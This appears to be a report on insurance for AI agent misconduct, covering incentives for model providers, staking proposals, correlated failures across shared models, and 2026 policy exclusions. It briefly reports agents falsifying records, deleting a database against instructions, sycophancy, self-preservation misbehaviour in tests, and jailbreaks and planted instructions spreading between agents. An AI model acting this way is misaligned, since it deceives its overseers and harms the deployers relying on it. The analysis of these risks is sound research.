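The deployer controls an agent's permissions and supervision, but the model provider largely determines how the model tends to behave. The provider doesn't buy the deployer's policy, so a loss under that policy doesn't raise the provider's premium.

Deployers' premiums could still influence the provider if they affected which model deployers chose. Suppose 1,000 insured deployers each pay a provider $36,000 a year. For $2 million, the provider could retrain its model and cut each deployer's yearly chance of a $1 million loss by 1 percentage point. This would prevent $10 million in expected losses a year, but under the usual contracts the provider would save almost none of that money.

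Now suppose insurers charge $10,000 less for agents that run on a safer model. For a deployer, this equals a 28% cut in the model's price. If 56 of the 1,000 deployers would switch to a safer competitor unless the provider retrained its model, retraining would save the provider just over $2 million in revenue a year. Before subtracting the cost of serving those customers, the retraining would pay for itself within a year.

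Car insurance shows that insurers can influence a manufacturer that isn't their customer. In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe how car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags and fund an institute that tests and rates the crashworthiness of cars. Trout and colleagues want insurers to support a similar research body for AI agents.

The deployer's premium would have no effect on the provider if insurers charged the same for every model, or if every major model had the same fault. It would have little effect if switching models cost the deployer more than it saved, or if insured deployers provided little of the provider's revenue. A deployer that bought a finished agent from a software vendor may not be able to choose the model.

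Excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, would also weaken the insurer's influence. An insurer that never pays for such failures has no reason to charge more for a model prone to them. The deployer would bear those losses and might prefer a safer model, but it would have much less data for comparing models.

Ben-Shahar and Logue's comparison of product insurers suggests that the provider's insurer would have more influence than the deployer's. Health insurers pay for many injuries caused by consumer products, but they don't monitor which products their customers use or charge more for dangerous ones. A manufacturer's liability insurer collects detailed information about how the company designs, makes and inspects its products. A deployer's insurer is in between, because it pays for the deployer's losses but can ask which model the deployer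 has chosen. The provider's liability insurer could examine the model's development directly, but provider contracts leave the provider with little liability to deployers that could be insured.

### Whether insurers have improved conduct elsewhere

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can sometimes create better incentives for safety than governments can. Insurers have data on many customers' losses, so they may know better than a customer which precautions are worth the cost. They also save money whenever a customer avoids a covered loss.

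The Cato Institute article gives examples of insurers acting on this incentive. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. Car insurers often offer a 20% discount for Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so individual owners buy it less often than they should. An insurer with many customers has more reason to promote it.

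These examples show that insurers try to prevent losses, but not whether they prevent more losses than moral hazard causes. Ben-Shahar and Logue's evidence on workplace injuries is more direct. When insurers based each employer's premium on that employer's injury record, safety appears to have improved, especially at larger firms.

Police liability insurance is a closer comparison for agent misconduct, because it covers an organization for harm by people who act on its behalf. The legal scholar John Rappaport interviewed more than thirty insurance representatives, lawyers, police chiefs and others for a study of it, according to the legal scholarship review site Jotwell. He summarized the study in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Policies often cover even intentional acts such as assault, which Rappaport thinks could create serious moral hazard. But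 insurers also provide training and threaten not to renew a city's policy unless the city dismisses officers who behave badly (Carrier Management, 2016). An insurer of AI agents could similarly refuse to renew unless the deployer restricted or replaced a misbehaving agent.

Rappaport's interviews show how insurers put pressure on police departments, but not how much misconduct that pressure prevented. Measuring the effect by comparing cities with and without commercial insurance would also be difficult, because insurance varies with city size, and so do many other things that affect policing. According to the LPE Project, large cities tend to insure themselves, while about 30% of mid-sized cities buy liability insurance directly on the commercial market.

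Directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders who are sued over how they ran the company, gives less reason for optimism. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research by Baker and Griffith showing that these insurers often fail to take measures that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. It also cites a study of employment liability insurers, which mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on running a healthy workplace. This focus on lawsuits is less of a danger when the policy covers the deployer's own losses, because legal tactics can't bring back money that an agent has sent to the wrong account.

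Abraham and Schwarcz are skeptical more generally of relying on insurers to improve safety. Trout reports that they see a deductible as the absence of insurance rather than as a way for insurers to manage moral hazard. The $1 million example supports their point, because a larger deductible only brings the deployer closer to the care it would have taken without insurance. To make the deployer more careful than that, the insurer must provide something else, such as better information about the risk.

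Abraham and Schwarcz point out that competition can discourage insurers from making customers safer. If an insurer pays to improve a deployer's controls, a competitor that paid nothing can offer that deployer a lower premium. The first insurer may recover its costs only if the deployer stays for several years.

The studies of accidents and pollution that Trout cites have mixed results. One found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Another found that American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and became another 30% safer. Insurance seems to reduce severe pollution accidents such as oil spills, but its effect on frequent, minor pollution is weak at best and may be harmful. If the same is true of AI agents, insurers will do more to prevent rare disasters than to prevent everyday payment errors.

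Cyber insurers deal with similar technology and many of the same customers. Some have required multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm their identity in more than one way when they log in. But Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, found that cyber insurers had trouble pricing the risk of individual companies. Premiums depend heavily on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and sector. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who reduced clients' liability by burying damaging information, which can increase the risk of harm.

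Trout's own review of cyber insurers' finances is more favorable. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, but the industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to unforeseen effects of the pandemic, and later returned to their earlier level.

These figures suggest that cyber insurers have usually charged enough to cover their claims, but they don't show that insurance improved the insured companies' security. As Trout acknowledges, insurers also protected their profits by excluding or limiting coverage for catastrophes.

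The research on police, directors and cyberattacks is only indirect evidence about fidelity insurance. Fidelity insurers require controls, but as the Wisconsin case showed, employers don't always carry them out. A direct test would compare similar employers with different deductibles or required controls, including employers that had no thefts.

### Trout's conditions for insurance to reduce harm

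Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only if something is already leading customers to take too little care. If they would take the right amount of care without insurance, coverage can only make them less careful. Common reasons for too little care include having too few assets to pay for the harm, pressure from competitors, an expected government bailout and overconfidence. The insurer must also be able and willing to correct the problem.

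Suppose the deployer in the $1 million example has only $300,000 in assets, so its creditors would bear the rest of the loss. The control saves the deployer only $12,000 a year, so it wouldn't buy the control even without insurance. An insurer that covered the full loss could cut the premium from $50,000 to $10,000 if the deployer adopted the control, which would make the control worth buying.

But the deployer would have little reason to buy this policy. Its expected loss without insurance is only $15,000 a year, while the policy and the control together cost $30,000. Trout therefore thinks a law must require coverage when firms are shielded from their own liabilities in this way. A lender could also require the deployer to buy insurance as a condition of a loan.

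Overconfidence is easier to correct with voluntary insurance. Suppose a deployer with ample assets thinks the control would cut the chance of a loss from 1% to 0.2%, when the actual reduction would be from 5% to 1%. It expects to save only $8,000, so it doesn't buy the control. If an insurer with better information offers a $30,000 discount for using the control, the deployer has a good reason to buy it. However, a deployer that underestimates its risk may also think the insurance is too expensive.

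Whether insurers make the effort depends on their customers and competitors. They do more for large commercial customers than for small ones, because the cost of assessing a customer is easier to justify on a large policy. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers also tend to prevent losses better, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. Insurers are fairly good at pricing risks they have recognized, according to Trout, but the September 11 attacks and pandemic shutdowns caught them unprepared.

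Trout then applies these conditions to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. He concludes that insurance could greatly reduce catastrophic harm from their models, but little of this will happen without a carefully designed law. A broad requirement for developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of coverage would achieve little, because insurers would wait for claims data and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

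Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of liability coverage for specific catastrophes. The developers would have to buy it from a financially strong outside insurer, preferably a mutual that they formed together. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of this coverage to cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million. Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million voluntarily, so the government would have to press insurers or developers to set up a new institution.

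Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund this research. Trout relies mainly on economic theory and doesn't estimate how much harm insurance would prevent. A single insurer could even obstruct safety research, because if courts judge negligence by comparing a company with its competitors, better practices at one company could make the others liable more often. Trout acknowledges this danger and recommends strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

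Employee dishonesty coverage for deployers would be very different from the insurance Trout recommends.

| | Trout's proposal for developers | Employee dishonesty coverage for deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the loss | Mostly outsiders | The deployer |
| Number of policyholders | A few | Many |
| Policy limit | About $2 billion or more | Usually far lower |
| Insurer | One specialist | Competing insurers |
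| Main reasons for too little care | Competition, overconfidence, harm too large to pay for | Overconfidence, too few assets |

Deployers already have a strong reason to be careful because they lose their own money, so insurers have less room to make them more careful. Coverage is most likely to help deployers that misjudge their agents, provided the insurer knows more than they do. If a deployer is well informed and has enough assets, an insurer can usually do no more than keep coverage from making that deployer less careful.

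### Staking money on an agent's honesty

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes applying financial incentives to the AI agent itself. An insurer, which could be another AI agent, puts up money to guarantee a working agent's conduct. In return, it receives a premium and access to the agent's private logs. A user who suffers a loss can claim from that money, and an independent verifier decides disputes. The working agent may also put up its own money, which it loses if it misbehaves.

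Hu and Chen prove that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behavior. The insurer's stake must cover the loss, and users must be able to afford a dispute. The condition for the agent to be honest is:

agent's stake + value of its future business > gain from misbehaving

An agent with a $5,000 stake and future business worth $20,000 would therefore turn down a dishonest gain of $15,000. The proof assumes that the agent is rational and indifferent to risk, and that the verifier always knows whether the agent was honest.

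There is little reason to think that today's AI agents weigh money this way. Mythos 5, for example, had no use for money in the AISI test, so a larger stake might not have changed its behavior. The condition also doesn't help with honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads an invoice hasn't chosen to misbehave.

The condition makes more sense if the business that runs the agent stands to lose the stake and future customers, because the business chooses how carefully to control the agent, even though it can't choose whether the agent behaves honestly. In the $1 million example, the control costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of a loss by 4 percentage points. It is worth buying if the stake and the value of future customers together exceed $500,000, which is also the deductible at which the control breaks even. A stake would therefore affect the business much as a deductible does.

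Future business is a less dependable incentive than money already at stake. It gives no incentive to a company that is about to retire the agent, and little to one that can easily restart the agent under a new name. Hu and Chen recognize that accountability is undermined when new identities are easy to create. Without the future business in the example, the $5,000 stake wouldn't outweigh the $15,000 gain.

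The condition also becomes harder to meet when the verifier makes mistakes. Let q be the chance that a dishonest agent is caught and e the chance that an honest one is wrongly penalized. The condition becomes:

(q − e) × (agent's stake + value of its future business) > gain from misbehaving

With q at 60% and e at 5%, the left side falls from $25,000 to $13,750, and the $15,000 gain becomes worth taking. Agents that falsify their records, as Replit's did, would lower q further. Hu and Chen suggest keeping signed logs in protected hardware but acknowledge that it has weaknesses too.

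Mistakes by the verifier could also encourage false claims. Suppose each side in a dispute must put up a $200 bond, and the loser forfeits its bond to the winner and pays the verifier's $1,000 fee. If the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, a dishonest user would profit on average from any false claim above $10,600. Higher bonds would discourage false claims but would also make it harder for honest users to dispute a refusal.

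Hu and Chen list moral hazard and adverse selection among their unsolved problems, and they want researchers to measure whether insurance changes how often agents misbehave. Researchers could begin by giving the same agent the same tasks many times and telling it in only half of the runs that it would lose a stake for misconduct. If it misbehaved equally often either way, the stake could improve its conduct only by making the people who run it more careful.

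## When many insured agents fail together

An insurer can charge the right premium on average and still go bankrupt if too many customers claim in the same year. Employee theft insurers rarely face this danger because thefts at different companies are mostly unrelated. But AI agents that run on the same model may well fail at the same time.

### Why employee thefts rarely cluster

Most employee thefts are unrelated, like those at FPPF and in Douglas County, which is why pooling them works. Some have a common cause, though. Several clerks may steal together, but that counts as one occurrence and doesn't make clerks elsewhere more likely to steal. Cheating can also spread through a whole firm. The American bank Wells Fargo dismissed roughly 5,300 employees over about five years up to 2016 for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Many of those employees had been under pressure to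 meet sales targets. The cheating involved only one employer, and much of the harm fell on customers, whose losses fidelity coverage generally doesn't pay for.

A bad practice that spreads through an industry is more dangerous for an insurer. Barksdale, the mortgage broker's vice president, said all lenders advanced money early, as he did. If he was right, an insurer that covered many mortgage brokers could have received similar claims from several of them.

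Recessions could increase theft in every industry at once. Many of the thieves in ACFE's study had financial difficulties, so theft probably becomes more common when more people are short of money. The study doesn't show how much more common, but an insurer could manage even a large increase. If 1,000 employers normally have ten thefts a year and a recession raises the number by half, the insurer pays for 15.

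### What one shared cause does to 1,000 policies

Consider an insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Ignoring deductibles, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from the average, is:

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

The insurer will almost never pay $20 million or more in a year.

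If each deployer's yearly chance of a loss stays at 1% but half of that risk comes from a fault in a shared AI model, then about once in 100 years the fault causes a $1 million loss at half of the deployers. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but the standard deviation rises to about $49 million. It pays about $5 million in a year without the fault and about $500 million in a year with it.

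If the insurer sets aside 35% of premiums for expenses and profit, it charges about $15,400 per policy, and the bad year costs more than 32 years of premiums. The insurer would probably have no warning, because the chance of ten years without the shared failure is about 90%. During those years it would pay out only a third of its premiums and appear to be overcharging.

Xu and colleagues give a general formula for this effect. As the number of policies grows, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss per policy approaches:

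q(1 − q) × (E[Y_sys] − E[Y_id])²

Here q is the yearly chance of the shared failure, E[Y_sys] is the average loss per policy in a year when it happens, and E[Y_id] is the average in any other year. In the example, q is 1% and the two averages are $500,000 and about $5,000. The standard deviation is therefore about $49,000 per policy. The formula doesn't include the number of policies, so the insurer can't reduce the standard deviation by selling more.

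| Policies | Standard deviation per policy, independent losses | Standard deviation per policy, with the shared failure | Cost of the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,100 | $49,000 | $500 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 | $5 billion |
| 100,000 | $300 | $49,000 | $50 billion |

The insurer must have enough capital to survive the bad year. If investors put up $500 million and want 10% a year for risking it, the cost is $50,000 per policy, five times the expected loss. If losses were independent, $10 million would nearly always be enough and would cost $1,000 per policy.

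Unrelated policies help in a way that more policies of the same kind don't. A large insurer can use the same $500 million to back its AI agent, hurricane and fire coverage, because a hurricane and a model failure are unlikely to happen in the same year. An insurer that covers only AI agents can't share its capital this way.

### Where a shared failure could come from

A fault at a model provider is the most obvious way for many insured agents to fail together. The figure of more than 80% that Trout and colleagues cite is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's combined share of the market for businesses that build on AI models. Investors' surveys disagree about which of the three leads. According to *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI receives about 56% of large companies' spending on models, and 44% of these companies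 use Anthropic's models in production. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the 100 executives a16z surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, from mid-2025, puts Anthropic first with 32% of business usage, then OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. The two firms measured different things, and each has an interest in the result, because a16z has invested in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic. But the top three have 77% of the market by Menlo's measure and an expected 89% by a16z's. A failure that hits half of an insurer's customers, as in the example, is therefore plausible if the fault affects all of one provider's main models, though providers usually offer several models, which can have different faults.

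A provider can also cause trouble by changing a model on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A payment agent that became more agreeable overnight might be quicker to believe a supplier's false claim that an invoice was overdue. Retiring a model carries similar risks, because many deployers have to move to a replacement at about the same time.

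Deployers share tools as well as models. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked customer data. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. An outage at one of them could stop many agents at once, but this matters less for agent misconduct because a stopped agent can't misdirect money and crime policies exclude lost income.

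Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that work on models from different providers, and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues say these attacks have so far been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

Agents may also mislead each other. In one experiment, two agents correctly recognized a scam but then relied on each other's agreement instead of checking independently. If one company's payment agent instead accepted a false change to a supplier's bank details and passed it on to other companies' agents, they might treat it as confirmed.

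Finally, a court ruling can increase the cost of many policies at once. The American market for business liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine. Fidelity insurers had a similar problem when courts widened the meaning of "dishonest". If a court decided that an agent's misreading of an invoice was an unauthorized act, every insurer with the same wording could face similar claims. Insurers could change the wording at renewal, but not in policies they had already sold.

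### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If models from different providers failed independently, an insurer could protect itself by spreading its customers among providers. Research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen suggests that this protection is limited, because apparently independent systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions (Business Quarter, *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026).

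*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

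Shared mistakes were more strongly linked to the models' accuracy than to having the same provider. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones that other accurate models also make.

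*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) challenges this kind of measurement by showing that the apparent similarity between models can virtually disappear under a different definition of independence. Random choice, for example, is a low standard because some wrong answers are tempting enough that unrelated people would often pick them too. This is a good objection to the argument that AI models are unusually alike, but it is less reassuring for an insurer. If two agents make the same mistake, the insurer has to pay both claims, whether the cause was similar models or a confusing invoice.

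*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

A correlation can be converted into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have an average error correlation of ρ, the number is:

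N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, but ten agents were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. As in the insurance example, adding more such models would remove only the independent part of the risk, so the variance of their average behavior would never fall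 below about half that of a single model.

They also tested what happens when every agent receives the same false information. In a simulated market, agents read comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. Every trade moved the price toward its true value when the comments were neutral, but the false comments reduced that share to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model, in markets made up entirely of AI agents. The same false story misled models from both Anthropic and Google. A fraudster could try to mislead many companies' agents in a similar way by sending the same fake invoice to thousands of companies.

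Programming is closer to the work agents do for businesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

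Only some of the research concerns misconduct rather than mistakes. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants in scenarios that gave an agent a reason to misbehave. The variants misbehaved in 22% to 98% of tests, and eight of the ten did so in more than 65%. However, model families reacted in opposite ways to scenarios about loyalty and about self-preservation. This difference would give some protection to an insurer whose customers use several model families, because the same situation might not lead all of the families to misbehave.

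None of these experiments measured insured losses, and models can share a weakness without causing losses in the same year. Suppose every agent misreads invoices that don't name a currency, but the costly misreadings happen to different deployers at different times. If this raises every deployer's yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 2%, an insurer that priced for 1% will pay about $20 million a year instead of the $10 million it expected. That is a serious pricing mistake, but the insurer can correct it at renewal.

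The $500 million year happens only if one trigger reaches many companies at once, such as a model update, a fraud campaign or a change in a common invoice format. An insurer therefore needs to know which models its customers' agents use, and which updates, tools and outside information they receive at the same time.

### Backup models and fast fixes

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a provider's failure might cause less damage than its market share suggests. Most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup model from another provider ready, and developers fix known flaws quickly.

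Many large companies use more than one provider. In a16z's survey, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* also says companies often use the two together. But a company that writes software with one model and answers customers with another may not have a backup for either.

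A backup is most useful in an outage, because an outage is easy to detect, and misconduct may not be. Trout and colleagues point out elsewhere in their report that a failing agent often still looks healthy while it produces plausible but wrong results. For example, a program that switches models when the first one stops responding won't switch when that model pays the wrong account.

Fast fixes can reduce the number of companies affected. If the provider in the example withdrew its faulty model after losses at 50 deployers instead of 500, the bad year would cost about $50 million. Replacing models frequently also prevents old flaws from building up unnoticed for decades, as happened with some toxic products. But an agent can do damage in seconds, as at PocketOS, and the agreeable version of GPT-4o was in use for about a week. Each update can also introduce a new fault, which would reach every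 deployer as quickly as a fix.

An insurer could slow this down by requiring customers to adopt updates in groups. If the 500 deployers on the faulty model updated in ten groups of 50, and the first group's losses became known before the second updated, the fault would reach only 50 deployers. The requirement would need an exception for security fixes, because attackers could exploit the known flaw while deployers waited. The provider would also have to keep the old version available.

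### Testing a provider's failure against the criteria for insurability

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues judge AI risks by six criteria, which they condensed from a classic 1982 list. The table gives their verdicts on a failure at a major model provider.

| Criterion | Does a provider's failure meet it? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Yes | Deployers don't choose when a model fails |
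| The insurer can assess how likely and how large losses are | Partly | Providers publish accounts of past incidents, but there are few to learn from |
| Losses are independent | No | Every company using the model can have a loss at once |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | No | The number of companies using the model is large and growing |
| The premium is affordable | No | A premium that covered the worst case would cost more than customers would pay |
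| Customers don't cause the loss deliberately or through moral hazard | Yes | Deployers don't control the provider |

Most of the problems arise because the agents' failures are not independent. This is also why the premium fails the test, as the $50,000 cost of capital per policy illustrates.

Two of the verdicts are debatable. A single insurer can cap its largest possible loss, because 1,000 policies with $1 million limits can't cost it more than $1 billion, but the insurance market as a whole has no such cap. Leung and colleagues are also too generous on moral hazard. Deployers don't control the provider, but they choose the model and what the agent may do, and both choices affect how much a faulty model can cost them.

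Leung and colleagues find that hallucination meets all six criteria, partly because deployers' losses from it are often independent. But one of their examples of a provider's failure is a change that makes a model hallucinate on a certain kind of prompt. A false output that is insurable when it harms one deployer is therefore no longer insurable when it harms thousands. This makes it hard for an insurer to exclude losses on that scale by describing their cause.

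### Ways to limit or spread the loss

An insurer can limit its own payments or pay someone else to take part of the loss. The table shows who would bear the $500 million loss in the example.

| Arrangement | Insurer pays | Deployers bear | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $500 million | $0 | $0 |
| Sublimit of $100,000 per policy for shared failures | $50 million | $450 million | $0 |
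| Cap of $50 million per shared failure across all policies | $50 million | $450 million | $0 |
| Exclusion of model failures | $0 | $500 million | $0 |
| Reinsurance or a catastrophe bond for losses above $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $450 million |

Deployers recover the same amount under the sublimit and the cap when the failure is very large, but they recover more under the cap when it is smaller. If the fault hits only 20 deployers, each still gets $100,000 under the sublimit, but the insurer can pay all 20 in full under the cap. The drawback of the cap is that a deployer can't know in advance how much it will receive, and the insurer may have to wait for other claims before dividing the money.

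Insurers could also limit the share of their customers who use any one model. With a 20% limit, a fault confined to one model would cost the insurer at most $200 million. But an insurer that turned away users of the most popular models would lose much of the market, and the experiments suggest that models from different providers are only partly independent.

With reinsurance, the insurer in the example would keep the first $50 million of the loss and pass on the other $450 million. The reinsurer's expected payment would be $4.5 million a year, but it would charge more than that to cover the cost of its capital. Reinsurers can balance AI failures against earthquakes and other unrelated disasters, but they can't balance one AI insurer against another if both insurers' customers use the same models. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, thinks insurers could absorb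 a very large loss at one company but would struggle to price a provider's mistake that harms many companies.

A catastrophe bond raises the money from investors before any loss. They receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified event happens. Setting aside the full amount means the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay, but it also makes the coverage expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the coverage in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

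Leung and colleagues think these bonds haven't appeared for AI because nobody has agreed on a suitable trigger. A bond might pay out when a provider withdraws a model within a month of its release. But a provider can withdraw a model that has cost deployers nothing, or quietly correct one that has misdirected millions of dollars without withdrawing it.

Trout and colleagues also support Trout's proposal for a developers' mutual. They point to the mutual that insures American nuclear power plants. Its members have a strong reason to check each other's safety. AI developers could also check each other, and they can correct their own models. Under current provider contracts, however, a developers' mutual would pay few of the deployers' losses.

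A mutual owned by deployers would cover the right losses, but its risk would be as concentrated as that of the insurer in the example. Each of the 1,000 members, including the 500 that had just suffered a loss, would have to contribute $500,000 to pay for the bad year. Leung and colleagues think such a mutual is plausible within an industry, provided it covers routine losses itself and buys protection against the largest ones.

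A government can carry losses that private insurers can't, because it can borrow and spread the cost over decades. Trout and colleagues describe the American system for nuclear accidents as a model. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout and colleagues think private markets could handle AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The $500 million failure is far below that limit, but a similar failure among 100,000 policyholders would exceed it, costing $50 billion.

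A government backstop has the greatest moral hazard of the structures that Leung and colleagues compare. They also doubt that governments will create one before a large AI loss forces them to. A backstop would be harder to justify for deployers' own losses than for injuries to the public, since deployers chose to use the agents and taxpayers didn't.

### Excluding failures of the model

Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the underlying model, including outages, hallucinations and systemic defects. This exclusion would protect insurers from the $500 million year, but it could also remove most of the coverage that a deployer wants. When an AI agent deletes a database against instructions or invents records, the model's behavior is often the reason, so the exclusion would resemble an employee theft policy that doesn't cover losses caused by an employee's bad character.

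The exclusion would also remove coverage for many losses that do not endanger the insurer's finances. In the example, a deployer's expected loss is $10,000 a year, of which $5,000 comes from the shared failure. If the model also causes 60% of the $5,000 in ordinary losses, the exclusion removes coverage for another $3,000. The deployer is then covered for only $2,000 of its expected loss, although the insurer needed protection only from the $5,000 from the shared failure.

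Claims would also become perverse. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, the insurer would blame the model for breaking the rules. To get paid, the deployer would have to argue that the excessive permissions it gave the agent caused the loss. A careful deployer that set narrow permissions and wrote good instructions would have the weakest claim, because it could blame little except the model.

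A cap on each shared failure is a better way to protect the insurer, because it depends on how many customers have losses rather than on whether the model was at fault. An isolated case of agent misconduct, the closest equivalent to one dishonest clerk, would stay fully covered up to the policy limit. With the $50 million cap, the insurer's expected payment per policy is about $5,500 a year, and the capital costs about $5,000 per policy instead of $50,000. The premium before expenses therefore falls from about $60,000 to $10,500.

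The policy must still define which losses belong to the same failure. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. An AI policy could group all losses that investigators trace to the same model update, or all losses that begin within the same 30 days and involve the same kind of error. The first definition needs good evidence about causes, and the second might combine unrelated mistakes. Under either definition, the deployers in the example would bear $450 million in the bad year unless a reinsurer, investors or the government agreed to cover it.

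## The AI agent coverage on sale in 2026

In 2026, a deployer that wants insurance for agent misconduct can rely on older policies that never mention AI, add an endorsement to its cyber policy, or buy from one of a few specialist insurers. No insurer appears to have announced an employee theft policy that counts AI agents as employees.

### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Silent coverage means that a policy pays for an AI loss because its wording doesn't exclude it. Affirmative coverage names AI losses and sets a price for them. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), liability and cyber insurers covered AI losses silently for most of the period in which businesses adopted AI. About twenty years ago, insurers similarly found that ordinary property and liability policies were covering data breaches the insurers had never priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate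 cyber policies.

Silent coverage can be generous, but a deployer finds out how generous only when it makes a claim. It also does little for safety, because an insurer that hasn't thought about AI agents doesn't ask what they have permission to do and offers no discount for restricting them.

In January 2026, Verisk's ISO introduced three optional exclusions for US general liability policies, which pay when a business is liable for injuring people, damaging their property, or causing harms such as libel. The table follows Verisk's summary, as reproduced in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

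| Endorsement | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under coverage for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. An AI agent built on a language model easily fits this definition because it works by producing text and code. Other systems are harder to classify, such as Lyons's example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices. A system that only accepts or rejects parts creates no content in the usual sense, but an insurer could argue that each decision is a "response".

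The exclusion also applies when the connection between the AI and the harm is loose. Employee theft coverage pays for loss "resulting directly from" theft, while CG 40 47 removes coverage for harm "arising out of" generative AI. Suppose an agent leaves a spill off a shop's cleaning schedule, a worker walks past it, and a customer slips. The worker's carelessness might be the more direct cause, but the insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of the agent's schedule.

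Insurers moved quickly to make such exclusions available. By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states, but these records don't establish the headline's claim about thousands of policies, because a filing only allows an insurer to use a form. Five companies that each filed all three endorsements in 49 states would create 735 records before adding an exclusion to any policy. One filing could also lead to exclusions on thousands of policies.

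In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the endorsements, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected some version of an AI exclusion to spread rapidly to most kinds of coverage, but couldn't yet say how broad insurers' own exclusions would be. She thought some insurers would hold back from sweeping exclusions, which make a policy less attractive to customers, and others would cover the risk for an extra premium.

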